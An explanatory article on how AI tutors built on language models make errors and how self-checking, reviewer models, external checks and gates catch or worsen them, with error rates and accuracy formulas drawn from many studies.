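# Self-checking in AI tutors: how language models review and correct their answers before students see them

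## Tutor errors and the idea of checking before sending

An AI tutor is a program that uses a large language model to hold a written conversation with a student about schoolwork. A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. These tutors can explain a rule, comment on an answer or offer a hint at any hour and to any number of students, but they sometimes state a false rule, miscalculate or tell a student that correct work is wrong. Self-checking refers to methods that look for such mistakes after the model has written a message and before the student reads it.

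The model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given the text so far, and the software picks one, appends it and repeats. That text includes a prompt, which usually contains instructions, the problem, the conversation and often some material about the answer. In *Turning Errors into Successes*, Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026) used a setup typical of current tutors. They gave Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash a word problem, the correct equation and a prewritten explanation, and instructed it to withhold the answer and guide the student with questions. One problem asked for an equation for a rectangular yard with 500 feet of fencing and a 10-foot gate. When a participant typed x + 2y = 500, the model asked for the perimeter without a gate, then what the gate changes, then whether the gate takes up the whole side,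 and the participant arrived at 2x + 2y − 10 = 500. No human reviewed the messages, and the tutor brought participants to a correct equation after 131 of their 206 errors, so an unchecked tutor can be useful.

A language model writes by generating likely continuations of the text so far, and nothing in this procedure tests whether they are true. The likely continuation of a line of algebra is usually correct because most of the algebra in the training text is correct, but a wrong step in the right style can also be likely. If a reply opens with "Not quite" before the model has worked through the student's solution, the likely continuation is an explanation of a mistake, even if the student made none. Many recent models generate reasoning before the visible reply, which makes this error rarer.

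The result is usually called hallucination, meaning generated content that contradicts the facts, the material supplied, or itself. The Learning Agency's *Where LLMs Fail* attributes hallucinations to how developers train the models, not simply to random error. *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) points out that most public chatbots sound confident and eloquent by default, even when hallucinating.

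### Three kinds of error

Suppose a student is solving 3x − 5 = 10, where the answer is x = 5.

A message that advises the student to subtract 5 from both sides and get 3x = 5 has **wrong subject content**, because the mathematics is false no matter which student reads it.

A tutor's reply can contain a **wrong judgement of the student's work** even if every rule it states is true. For example, a student correctly writes 3x = 15 and then x = 5, but the tutor asks them to recheck the sign in the first line. The opposite mistake, approving bad work, is harder to see. *Catching The Correct Answer Trap* (Imran and Bulathwela, 2026) gives the example of a student who solves (−8) − (−5) by taking 5 from 8 and adding a minus sign because the problem contains negative numbers. The answer, −3, is correct, but the same method also gives −3 for (−5) − (−8), which is 3. A tutor that checks only the final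 answer will praise the student and leave the misconception in place.

A tutor's message can contradict the problem, for example by beginning "Since 3x + 5 = 10" when the problem gives a different equation. It can also contradict itself, for example by congratulating the student on x = 5 and then asking for a correction.

Each kind of error needs a different check. A calculator can expose the error in 3x = 5, but it can't show whether a student's reasoning was sound, and finding a miscopied equation requires comparing it with the original. Published error rates often mix these kinds. *From Solver to Tutor* (2026), a benchmark of mathematics tutoring, classes wrong calculations, flawed definitions and misjudged student answers all as factual errors.

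### How often tutors err

In *Beyond Final Answers*, Gupta, Reddig and colleagues (2025) had evaluators pose as students and ask five OpenAI models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4o, o1-mini and o1-preview) for help with 30 college algebra problems, which produced 150 dialogues. The final answer was right in 88.6% of them. Two reviewers then read everything the models had written and, on average, found 56.6% of the dialogues free of errors. In some dialogues, the model reached the right final answer after faulty intermediate steps, rejected a student's correct answer, or marked a correct step as wrong. The models rejected some correct answers only because of their form, such as √4 instead of 2, or the terms of a sum in a different order.

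GPT-4o did best, with one reviewer judging 70% of its dialogues fully correct and the other 80%. For o1-preview the figures were 73% and 50%, so the reviewers must have disagreed on at least seven of its 30 dialogues. Gupta and colleagues report a Cohen's kappa of about 0.82 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect), but given the reviewers' totals, it can be at most about 0.76. The ranking of the models is therefore not very reliable. The gap between final answers and whole dialogues is more reliable, because the reviewers' overall results were close, with one passing 58% of all dialogues and the other 55%.

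Language models can make errors in feedback even when they are given the correct answers. Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch (2025) studied such a system in *Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?* In January 2024, 70 students in Munich took a mock statistics exam of 38 exercises, and GPT-4 (version GPT-4-0613) commented on their answers. For each answer, the platform sent the model the task, the correct solution and the scoring guidelines. One author, who also grades the real exam, read all 2,389 pieces of feedback, and a colleague checked the ones flagged as wrong. They found errors in 167 (7.0%), using a broad definition that included anything likely to mislead a first-semester student. Errors were more common in feedback on wrong answers (137, or roughly 11%) than on right ones (30, or roughly 2.6%).

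All three kinds of error turned up in Munich:

- **Wrong content:** eight messages gave misleading explanations of ordinal variables (categories with an order), confusing them with unordered ones.
- **Wrong judgement:** ten students wrote that vacation spending rises by 0.3021 euros for each extra euro of income. The feedback marked them wrong and gave the answer as 30 cents, very likely because the model solution did.
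- **Contradiction:** fourteen messages displayed one formula for the chi-squared statistic and explained a different one. In another exercise, the model repeatedly took its figures from an earlier table after the exam had introduced a new one.

The errors also clustered in certain exercises. Thirteen exercises had none, while two had more than 60 between them. An instructor who read a handful of messages per exercise would probably have found those two.

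The 7% from Munich and the 43% of flawed dialogues in the algebra study are roughly consistent, because a modest error rate per message becomes a high rate per conversation. If each message has a 7% chance of containing an error, independently of the others, about 44% of eight-message dialogues will contain at least one (1 − 0.93⁸ ≈ 0.44). The close match is partly luck, since the subjects and standards differed. Other error rates vary widely, from 32% for ChatGPT's hints in an early test to well under 1% for Google's LearnLM in live lessons.

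These models are now old. The closest recent parallel to the Munich study is *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (AlGhamdi, 2026), in which Claude Opus 4.6 marked a handwritten computer graphics exam at a Saudi university using the supplied marking scheme. On 20 exam papers, its feedback was accurate for 92.8% of the items on which students had lost marks and 97.8% of those with full marks. As in Munich, errors were more common where the student had gone wrong. The model repeatedly gave credit for the right keywords when the idea behind them was missing. AlGhamdi, who teaches the course, was the only person to code the feedback, and the exam and scoring differed from Munich's, so comparing the two results does not show how much the models have improved.

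A wider comparison of current models comes from Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues (2026), in *TrussTutor-Bench*. They gave thirteen models 200 engineering problems about trusses, which are frameworks of straight bars, and tested three abilities separately. On their own, the models solved between 64.5% and 97.0% of the problems. Asked to find a single planted error in a neatly typeset student solution, they scored between 90.4% and 100%, although the error nearly always sat in the first or second step, which made it easier to guess. In the remaining test the student's solution was correct, but the student insisted that it was wrong and cited friends, a professor and the answer key. Here the models came apart:

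| Model | Solved the problem alone | Confirmed correct work despite the student's doubts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.0% | 96.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 78.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 95.0% | 98.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.0% | 70.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 91.5% | 90.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 86.0% | 92.5% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 74.0% | 46.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 64.5% | 76.0% |

The models rejected correct solutions even on problems they had solved themselves. Gemini 4 Argon did so in 1.6% of these cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 25.5% and GLM-5.3-Flash in 50%. Apostolakis and colleagues did not run the same test with a neutral question, so some of these rejections may come from a general tendency to find fault rather than from deference to the student.

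Models still approve bad reasoning too. Imran and Bulathwela tested Gemini 3 Flash on real answers from Eedi, a mathematics platform. It flagged 84% of the 61 answers that were right for the wrong reason, but also 6% of the soundly reasoned ones. Right answers with wrong reasoning make up less than 2% of student work, so even this model would raise about four false alarms for each real case it caught. Models are also better at spotting a mistake than at locating it. *Knowledge Distillation for Automated AI Tutor Evaluation* (2026) used a scoring model to grade replies from four commercial systems, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ChatGPT 5.5 Instant. The systems identified the student's mistake in 91.5% to 100% of cases but located it in only 72.5% to 78%.

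Small models, which are cheap enough for a school to run itself, do far worse. *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation* (Petukhova, Nguyen and Kochmar, 2026) used GPT-5 to judge whether tutor replies were factually sound. GPT-5 passed 96.2% of its own replies, 38.1% of those from GPT-4.1-nano and 13.7% of those from the open model Qwen3-8B. It may have favoured its own replies, but hardly enough to explain that gap. *MisconceptDialogue* (Lee, Woo and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on a mixture of right and wrong student answers. On average, the models recognised 44% of the correct answers when given only the student's last message, and 20% when given the whole conversation. They labelled answers as wrong more often as the conversation in the prompt got longer.

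### What wrong messages do to learners

Two experiments from the 2025 Learning at Scale conference tested whether errors like these do harm, and their results point in different directions.

In *When LLMs Hallucinate*, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues had 252 learners work through twelve mathematics problems on an online tutoring platform, randomly assigning them to four conditions. One group received model-written feedback that was always correct, another received feedback with errors in half of the messages, a third received feedback with errors in every message, and a control group received no feedback. The researchers measured learning gain as the difference in score on identical questions before and after. Feedback that was always correct and feedback that was always wrong both produced significantly larger gains than no feedback, but the researchers reported no such advantage for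 feedback that was wrong half the time. Learners whose feedback was always wrong also reported significantly more confusion and spent significantly more time on the tasks than the control group.

Their explanation is that learners who met an error in every message noticed the errors, stopped trusting the feedback and thought harder. The ratings fit this explanation, since groups that saw more errors judged the feedback less accurate. Learners with more prior knowledge were better at judging its accuracy. Errors may still do harm when they are less frequent, but none of the four conditions resembled a tutor that is wrong in 7% of messages. Learners can notice that a tutor is unreliable if it is wrong every time, whereas they already trust one that is usually right by the time an error arrives.

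Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, studied conditions closer to ordinary use. They built a chatbot for introductory statistics, planted factual errors in some of its answers, and let 177 learners consult it as they liked while solving practice problems. The learners also had an online textbook, a search engine, and a button for reporting problems, with a small cash bonus for using it. Even so, they had about a 15% chance of reporting an error, according to *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), an article in Stevens News, which is published by lead author Tiffany Li's university. Learners who met the errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right, against 60% to 66% for those who did not, and the gap was largest among those who knew least beforehand. The difference is very large, although the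 design was quasi-experimental and the scores come from practice, not a later test.

The effect of a tutor's error seems to depend on whether the learner notices it, and beginners are poorly equipped to notice. Asking students to double-check the tutor is therefore a weak safeguard for those who most need one.

### The review loop

The alternative is to catch the error before the message goes out. *The Effects of Structured LLM-Generated Feedback on Programming Assignment Performance* (2026), for example, recommends automated fact-checking of feedback before the student sees it. Schemes of this kind share a structure, the **review loop**:

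1. **Generate.** The model writes a **draft**, a message that the student has not yet seen.
2. **Check.** A model, a program or a person examines the draft.
3. **Send, revise or withhold.** The software passes the draft on, returns it for rewriting, or holds it back. A revised draft may go through the check again, usually up to a fixed number of rounds. In place of a withheld draft the student might get a stock hint, a human tutor or nothing.

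Methods differ mostly in how they check the draft. In **self-correction**, a model revises its own earlier answer. This is **intrinsic self-correction** if the model has no outside help, such as a tool, answer key, test or another model. Given the draft that turns 3x − 5 = 10 into 3x = 5, the model rereads its own line. It may well notice the slip, since judging a finished line is a different task from producing one. But if the model made the mistake because it handles such equations badly, the same weakness can affect its check.

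An **external check** brings in information from outside the model. For example, a calculator can solve both equations and find that the first gives x = 5 and the second x = 5/3, so the step changed the solution. Answer keys, test suites for student programs and proof checkers are other examples. A **reviewer model** is a language model that judges the tutor's drafts. It adds a second opinion but may not add new facts. Any of these can serve as a **gate**, a check that decides whether a draft is sent but never rewrites it.

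The Munich platform put the answer key in its GPT-4 tutor's prompt, but this is not an external check in this sense because nothing compared the finished feedback with the key.

Four numbers describe how well a check works. **Error recall** is the share of wrong drafts that it flags, and the **false alarm rate** is the share of correct drafts that it flags. **Precision** is the share of sent messages that are good. **Coverage** is the share of cases in which the student receives an automatic message.

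If 70 of 1,000 drafts are wrong, which is about the Munich rate, a hypothetical gate with an error recall of 80% and a false alarm rate of 10% would stop 56 of the wrong drafts and 93 of the 930 correct ones. Precision would rise from 93% to 98.4%, but coverage would fall to 85.1%, and most of the withheld drafts would be correct. Revising flagged drafts instead of withholding them would keep coverage at 100%, but the model could turn some of the 93 correct drafts into wrong ones.

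## When a second look raises accuracy and when it lowers it

A check that finds most errors can still make a tutor less accurate, because revision sometimes introduces errors into correct drafts. The effect on accuracy depends on five quantities. Let p be the share of drafts that are correct before the check, r the error recall, and f the false alarm rate. Let c be the chance that revision corrects a flagged wrong draft, and b the chance that revision makes a correct draft wrong after a false alarm.

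### Revising flagged drafts

A correct draft becomes wrong only if the check flags it and the revision then breaks it, which has probability fb. A wrong draft becomes correct only if the check flags it and the revision repairs it, which has probability rc. Adding the correct drafts that survive to the wrong ones that revision repairs gives:

accuracy after revision = p(1 − fb) + (1 − p)rc

So revision helps only if (1 − p)rc, the share of drafts it repairs, exceeds pfb, the share it breaks.

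The table uses illustrative values of r = 0.6 and f = 0.1 for the check, and c = 0.5 and b = 0.3 for the revision step that follows. It applies them to 1,000 drafts from a tutor that is right 90% of the time and to 1,000 from one that is right 99% of the time.

| | 900 correct at the start | 990 correct at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts flagged | 60 | 6 |
| Wrong drafts repaired | 30 | 3 |
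| Correct drafts flagged | 90 | 99 |
| Correct drafts broken | 27 | about 30 |
| Correct after revision | 903 | about 963 |

The same check helps the weaker tutor slightly but nearly quadruples the better tutor's errors, because the better tutor has a tenth as many mistakes to repair and slightly more correct drafts to break. At these rates, the check breaks even when a tutor writes ten correct drafts for every wrong one, an accuracy of 90.9%. A tutor with the 93% accuracy of the Munich feedback would lose a little, dropping from 930 correct answers per 1,000 to about 923.

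According to *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026), a second look raises accuracy only if rc, the share of wrong answers it fixes, is more than p/(1 − p) times fb, the share of right answers it makes wrong. Here p is the tutor's accuracy before the check, so the multiplier is 3 for a tutor that is right 75% of the time, 19 at 95% and 99 at 99%. *The Calibration Floor* (Chen, Qu and Wang, 2026) turns the same condition into a minimum ratio of error recall to false alarms. The example check has a ratio of 6, which is enough at 90% accuracy, where the minimum is 5.4, but not at 99%, where it is 59.4.

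Better recall alone can't make self-checking improve the 99% tutor's accuracy. Even if the check found all ten errors and the revision step repaired every one, the tutor would gain 10 correct drafts and lose about 30. If the other rates stay the same, the false alarm rate must fall from 10% to about 1% to break even. A similar cut in the rate at which revision spoils correct drafts would have the same effect, because the losses depend on the product fb.

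A second look raises accuracy when a model corrects more wrong answers than it spoils right ones. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, asked models to answer school mathematics problems twice. GPT-4 Turbo corrected 23.9% of its wrong answers but changed 3.2% of its right answers to wrong ones, and its accuracy fell from 93.6% to 92.1%. At those rates, a second attempt would raise the accuracy of a model that started below about 88%. Qwen2.5-72B corrected only 7.5% of its wrong answers, but it spoiled only about one right answer in a thousand, and its accuracy rose from 95.7% to 95.9%.

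A second look can raise accuracy even when a model starts out highly accurate, provided it changes almost no correct answers to wrong ones. The clearest case is in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* by Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), where Gemini 3 Pro Preview went from 97% to 100% on logic puzzles without changing any correct answers to wrong ones. This is probably because a proposed solution to one of these puzzles is easy to check.

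Raising recall does not help if the checker flags nearly everything. In *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026) added a detector that flagged a chemical value when repeated samples disagreed. Recall on one type of value rose from 19% to at least 94%, but for Claude Sonnet 5 the detector also flagged 94% of the correct values, and the error rate did not fall. Their main check compared molecular formulas with a reference database and supplied the right formula when it found a mismatch. By the accounting, with r = 0.82 and c = 0.97, errors should have fallen from 22% to 4.5%, and they fell to 4%.

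Revision can also raise overall accuracy while making many correct answers wrong. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026), revision raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B on school mathematics problems by 25.5 percentage points, but 44 of the 230 answers that had been right became wrong. The formula gives equal weight to spoiled and corrected drafts. A tutoring company may reasonably give more weight to the spoiled ones, since each replaces a true message to a student with a false one.

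The formula also treats the four rates as constants, but they hold only for a particular check on a particular mix of problems. Reitich gave Llama 3.2 worked solutions by another model, Mistral, and had it solve 500 arithmetic problems again. This corrected 32 wrong answers and made 114 correct answers wrong. With the roles reversed, Mistral corrected 263 and made 10 wrong. Average rates for a mixture of easy and hard arithmetic predicted the overall result to within a percentage point, but were off by an average of 7.1 points when all the problems had the same depth (the number of nested operations). Rates that a school measures on algebra may therefore not hold for statistics.

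### Withholding flagged drafts

A gate never rewrites, so c and b drop out. It sends the correct drafts that it does not flag, p(1 − f), and the wrong drafts that it misses, (1 − p)(1 − r):

coverage = p(1 − f) + (1 − p)(1 − r)

precision = p(1 − f) / coverage

With the same check as before, if 900 of 1,000 drafts are correct, the gate sends 810 correct drafts and 40 wrong ones, so coverage is 85% and precision is 95.3%. If 990 are correct, it sends 891 correct drafts and 4 wrong ones, and precision is 99.6%. A gate raises precision whenever it flags wrong drafts at a higher rate than correct ones, so it can improve the messages of a tutor that revision would make worse. For the 99% tutor, however, it withholds 99 correct drafts to stop 6 wrong ones.

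How the tutor handles withheld cases then matters as much as the precision. In the example where 900 of 1,000 drafts are correct, the gate withholds 150 drafts, 90 of them correct and 60 wrong. If those 150 students get nothing, the number who receive a correct message falls from 900 to 810. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, found the same effect on a benchmark of real software bugs. When a coding agent had one attempt per bug, discarding the fixes that a model judged doubtful cut the share of bugs fixed from 32.5% to 25.1%. Sending a stock hint instead avoids false statements but may not address the student's difficulty. Passing the cases to a human tutor preserves quality if someone is free to take 150 of every 1,000 messages.

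The software can also generate a fresh draft and run it through the gate again. If every attempt has the same chance of being correct, Iyengar's formula gives the share of students who receive a correct message within N attempts as precision × (1 − (1 − coverage)^N). In the example, that share is 81% with one attempt and 93% with two, and it approaches 95.3% as N grows. A single revision of each flagged draft reached only 90.3%.

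That comparison overstates the benefit of retrying, because the withheld cases include more of the problems that the tutor is likely to get wrong. Suppose the tutor gets a problem right one time in ten. The gate passes 90% of the correct drafts and 40% of the wrong ones, so a draft that passes has only a 20% chance of being correct, however many attempts it took. Iyengar shows how much difficulty can vary between problems. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved competition mathematics problems 27% of the time on average. If all the problems had been equally hard, ten attempts would have produced at least one correct answer in 96% of cases. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

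### Repeating the loop

Suppose the software repeats the check and revision on all 1,000 drafts, including those that passed, using each round's output as the next round's input. The weaker tutor, which starts with 900 correct drafts, has 903, 905 and 906 after the first three rounds. The stronger tutor starts with 990 and has 963, 945 and 933. Both counts approach about 909, so the stronger tutor gradually loses its whole advantage. This limit is rc/(rc + fb) of the 1,000 drafts, the point at which each round breaks as many drafts as it repairs.

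Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived this limit in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* and tested it over five rounds with eight models, the largest being GPT-4 Turbo and Qwen-Max. The predicted curves closely matched the measured ones. Final accuracy converged on the same level even when the researchers set different starting accuracies.

Their derivation assumes that the rates stay the same from round to round, which other experiments contradict. In *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (2025), accuracy levelled off after one or two rounds, and for open-ended answers the rate of wrong changes grew over successive revisions. *Contextual Drag* (2026) reports that GPT-OSS-20B became steadily less accurate over repeated refinement, and attributes this to errors in earlier drafts, which remain in the prompt and make similar errors more likely in later attempts.

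Sending each draft as soon as it passes the check reduces the harm from repeated revision, because later rounds then apply only to flagged drafts. If the check judges every revision afresh, the number of correct messages in the example rises from 900 to about 925 for the 90% tutor and falls from 990 to about 976 for the 99% tutor. The 99% tutor does better this way than with a single round of revision, but worse than with no check.

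### When the check shares the tutor's mistakes

An error recall of 60% is an average over different kinds of error. Suppose that 60 of the 100 wrong drafts contain slips, such as a dropped sign, and 40 rest on a misconception shared by the tutor model and the check. If the check catches 90% of the slips and 15% of the misconceptions, it flags 54 + 6 = 60 drafts. Of the 40 wrong messages that reach students, 34 contain the misconception. These errors matter most because they sound coherent and the tutor will probably repeat them to the next student who asks.

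Running the same check a second time is then hardly worthwhile. Only six slips remain for it to find, so its recall on the surviving errors is 26%. It stops 10 or 11 more wrong drafts and, if its false alarms are random, another 81 correct ones. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) works out the general case for gates in a row. Each further gate adds less because the errors that survive the first gates are the ones the checker tends to miss. In one of Han's calculations, half the drafts are correct and each gate stops 70% of the errors. Five gates would bring precision to 99.8% if their mistakes were independent, but only to 95.3% if their mistakes had a moderate correlation of 0.3. If there are errors that the check never catches, adding gates cannot raise precision above a certain limit.

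Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, tested directly whether models overlook their own mistakes. Six small open models answered questions about medical images, and each then judged wrong answers from all six without knowing which model had written them. Every model was more likely to accept its own errors than the others' errors, with odds 2.3 to 8.5 times higher after adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were. Hiding the first answer and asking the model to solve the problem again helped little, because the model reached the same or a compatible wrong answer in 79% of cases. Medical images are a hard test for models of this size, so the figures may not apply to algebra.

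Different models can also share mistakes. Iyengar found that, of eight model judges tested on competition mathematics, at least six accepted a third of the wrong answers. A majority vote over nine calls to these judges accepted 53.4% of wrong answers, compared with 50.7% for a single call. The extra calls did help on graduate-level science questions, so the value of another opinion depends on how much the judges' mistakes overlap for that kind of problem.

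Recall also tends to fall as the tutor improves. In *Variation in Verification* (2025), Zhou, Xu and colleagues had 15 models judge one another's solutions. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Strong models made fewer surface errors, such as contradicting themselves, and carried their remaining mistakes consistently through the whole solution. The repair rate may fall too. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), the most accurate of three models corrected the smallest share of its own errors, though three models are too few to establish a trend.

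Keeping r at 0.6 in the 990 example was therefore optimistic. With a recall of 17%, the gate would stop about two of the ten wrong drafts and still withhold 99 correct ones. Han recommends measuring a check on the tutor's own errors, because its recall on planted mistakes or another model's mistakes can be much higher. To raise recall on the shared errors, Han suggests using a check that differs from the tutor, such as one from another model family or one that uses outside evidence.

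## Asking a model to review its own answer

The simplest check to build needs only another prompt. The software shows the model its own draft, asks what is wrong with it and has the model rewrite it. This is called intrinsic self-correction, and researchers have disagreed since 2023 about how often it fixes more answers than it spoils.

### Answer, critique, revise, stop

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, described the procedure that most later work copies or criticises. It uses three prompts and no training. For a tutor that mishandles 3x − 5 = 10, it would run like this:

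1. **Answer.** The model writes a draft: "Subtract 5 from both sides to get 3x = 5."
2. **Critique.** A second prompt asks the same model for feedback on the draft. The prompt includes examples of good feedback, which name the faulty phrase and propose a concrete change. Here a good critique would be that subtracting 5 does not cancel −5, so the student should add 5.
3. **Revise.** A third prompt contains the problem, the draft and the critique, and the model writes a new draft. Earlier drafts and critiques stay in the prompt, so that the model can avoid repeating its mistakes.
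4. **Stop.** The loop ends when the critique contains no further complaint, or after a fixed number of rounds. The experiments allowed at most four.

Madaan and colleagues tried this on seven tasks with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4. Four of the GPT-4 results show the range:

| Task | GPT-4 alone | GPT-4 with Self-Refine |
|---|---|---|
| Replying in a conversation | 25.4 | 74.6 |
| Writing a sentence that uses 20 to 30 given words | 15.0 | 45.0 |
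| Making a program faster | 27.3 | 36.0 |
| Solving school mathematics problems | 92.9 | 93.1 |

Each version's conversation score is the share of comparisons it won. The judges looked for engaging replies that showed an understanding of the user. These qualities matter in a tutor but have little to do with whether a reply is true. The loop hardly improved scores on mathematics, where answers were judged only on correctness.

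The critique step was the weak point. ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of its mathematics solutions was that everything looked good. About a quarter of those solutions were wrong, so the critique can have caught at most a quarter of the errors. When an outside source told the model which answers were wrong, the gain rose to more than five percentage points. Checking whether a sentence contains a required word only takes reading it, but checking whether a line of reasoning is valid requires the model to redo the reasoning. A tutor's self-review is therefore more likely to catch a message that is too long or gives away the answer than one with a plausible false step.

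Specific feedback also helped more than generic feedback. On a task of reversing a text's sentiment, ChatGPT scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and 0 when it revised without any. Most of the improvement came in the early revisions. On the word-inclusion task, average scores rose from 29.0 to 40.3 after the first revision, then to 46.7 and 49.7 after the second and third.

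Some of that improvement came from clearer instructions. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, noticed that the original prompt for the word-inclusion task never clearly asked for all the words, but the critique prompt did. When they added the requirement to the first prompt, GPT-3.5 included 81.8% of the words in a single call. Running Self-Refine on top of that took seven calls and lowered the figure to 75.1%. A developer who wants hints under 50 words should try stating that limit in the first prompt before building a loop to shorten them.

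### Checking facts one at a time

A general request to find mistakes doesn't specify where to look. Chain-of-Verification instead uses a list of small factual questions. In *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) had the model write a draft, write questions to test the facts in it, answer those questions and then revise the draft to fit the answers.

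Suppose a statistics tutor drafts the sentence "Ordinal variables are categories without an order." The model might then write the question "What is an ordinal variable?" and answer it correctly, which exposes the contradiction. It is less likely to answer correctly if the draft is still in the prompt, because models tend to repeat what they have already written. Dhuliawala and colleagues therefore compared several arrangements. In the joint version, the model writes both the questions and the answers in response to one prompt, which also contains the draft. In the factored version, the model answers each question in a separate prompt that does not contain the draft. A further version adds a step in which the model compares each answer with the draft and marks any conflict.

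They tested these on Llama 65B, an open model from early 2023. An automatic fact-checker scored the biographies that the model wrote, and the share of supported statements rose with each change:

| Method | Supported statements | Statements per biography |
|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 55.9% | 16.6 |
| Joint | 60.8% | 12.8 |
| Factored | 63.7% | 11.7 |
| Factored, with explicit comparison | 71.4% | 12.3 |

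Multiplying the two columns gives rough counts of true and false statements. Between the first row and the last, false statements fell from about 7.3 to 3.5 per biography and true ones from about 9.3 to 8.8, so the method worked mainly by removing false statements. It was less selective when the model listed people of a given profession born in a given city. Wrong names fell from 2.95 to 0.68 per list, but correct names also fell, from 0.59 to 0.38.

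The method works because a model often gets a fact wrong in a longer text but right when asked about it separately. Only about 17% of the names in Llama's lists were correct, but it answered about 70% of the individual verification questions correctly. Open questions also worked slightly better than yes/no questions on a harder list task, where the factored method had a precision of 22% with open questions and 19% with yes/no questions. In examples from ChatGPT, the model tended to agree with whatever claim a yes/no question contained, so "What is an ordinal variable?" is a better check than "Are ordinal variables unordered?"

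If the model makes the same factual error in its draft and in its check, the check will confirm the error. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) raises this objection for specialised fields such as engineering, where the model's knowledge may be limited or out of date. Dhuliawala and colleagues tested only directly stated facts, so their results do not cover faulty reasoning steps or misjudgements of a student's work.

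### Why the early gains disappeared

Other early experiments had reported large gains on reasoning problems. Huang and colleagues reran them and found that the gains depended on the software comparing each answer with the answer key and stopping the loop as soon as the answer was right.

They used three sets of questions: GSM8K (1,319 school mathematics problems), CommonSenseQA (1,221 multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge) and 100 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining several facts. The model answered, reviewed its answer under an instruction such as "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer", and then answered again. GPT-3.5 took the full sets, and GPT-4 took 200 questions from each of the first two and all 100 from HotpotQA. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

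| Model and questions | First answer | Answer key stops the loop | Self-review, one round | Self-review, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 |

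When the loop uses the answer key to decide which answers to revise, it never changes a correct one, so accuracy can only go up. Even random guessing would look like self-correction. CommonSenseQA has five options per question, so a program that replaced each wrong answer with a random untried option would fix half of its wrong answers within two tries. Starting from 75.8%, it would reach about 88%, close to the 89.7% that GPT-3.5 achieved.

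Without the answer key, GPT-3.5 was bad at deciding whether to keep an answer. It kept its first answer to about three quarters of the GSM8K problems, and when it changed one, it more often made a right answer wrong than a wrong answer right. Results on CommonSenseQA were much worse, probably because its wrong options are plausible and the instruction to find problems pushed the model towards them.

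Even a successful correction could contain a false explanation. In one problem, Christina has invited 16 friends and needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest, because a quarter of the guests won't come. GPT-3.5 first removed the four absent friends and then multiplied the remaining 12 by 0.75, which counts the absences twice. On review it reached the right number, 12 bags, but said its mistake was stating that Christina needs 0.75 bags per guest, which is correct according to the problem. An experiment that scores only final answers would count this as a success, but a tutor that sent the explanation to a student would be teaching something false.

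### Neutral wording and zero temperature

Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, argued that Huang and colleagues had tested the models under conditions that made them likely to fail. An instruction to "find problems" suggests that problems exist. Some of the tests also used a temperature of 1. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is, and at zero the model always picks the most probable one. Liu and colleagues set it to zero and asked the model, in effect, whether its response was the most appropriate answer to the question, without using the words "correct" or "incorrect".

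The wording of the prompt made a large difference. Across six question sets, GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy fell from 89.1% to 80.5% with Huang and colleagues' prompts, but rose to 89.7% with neutral ones. GPT-3.5, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B each gained about one point with neutral prompts, though the gains varied between question sets. GPT-3.5 improved by 16 points on 100 HotpotQA questions, but only from 75.92% to 76.00% on CommonSenseQA, or one more correct answer out of 1,221.

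Qwen 2.5 14B gained far more, rising from 74.5% to 88.6% on GSM8K. Its first answers were less accurate than those of the 3-billion-parameter model in the same family, which scored 85.2%. The larger model's low first score may have been due to something other than mathematical ability, such as badly formatted answers, which a second attempt would fix whatever the prompt. Even the "find problems" prompt raised its score to 86.2%.

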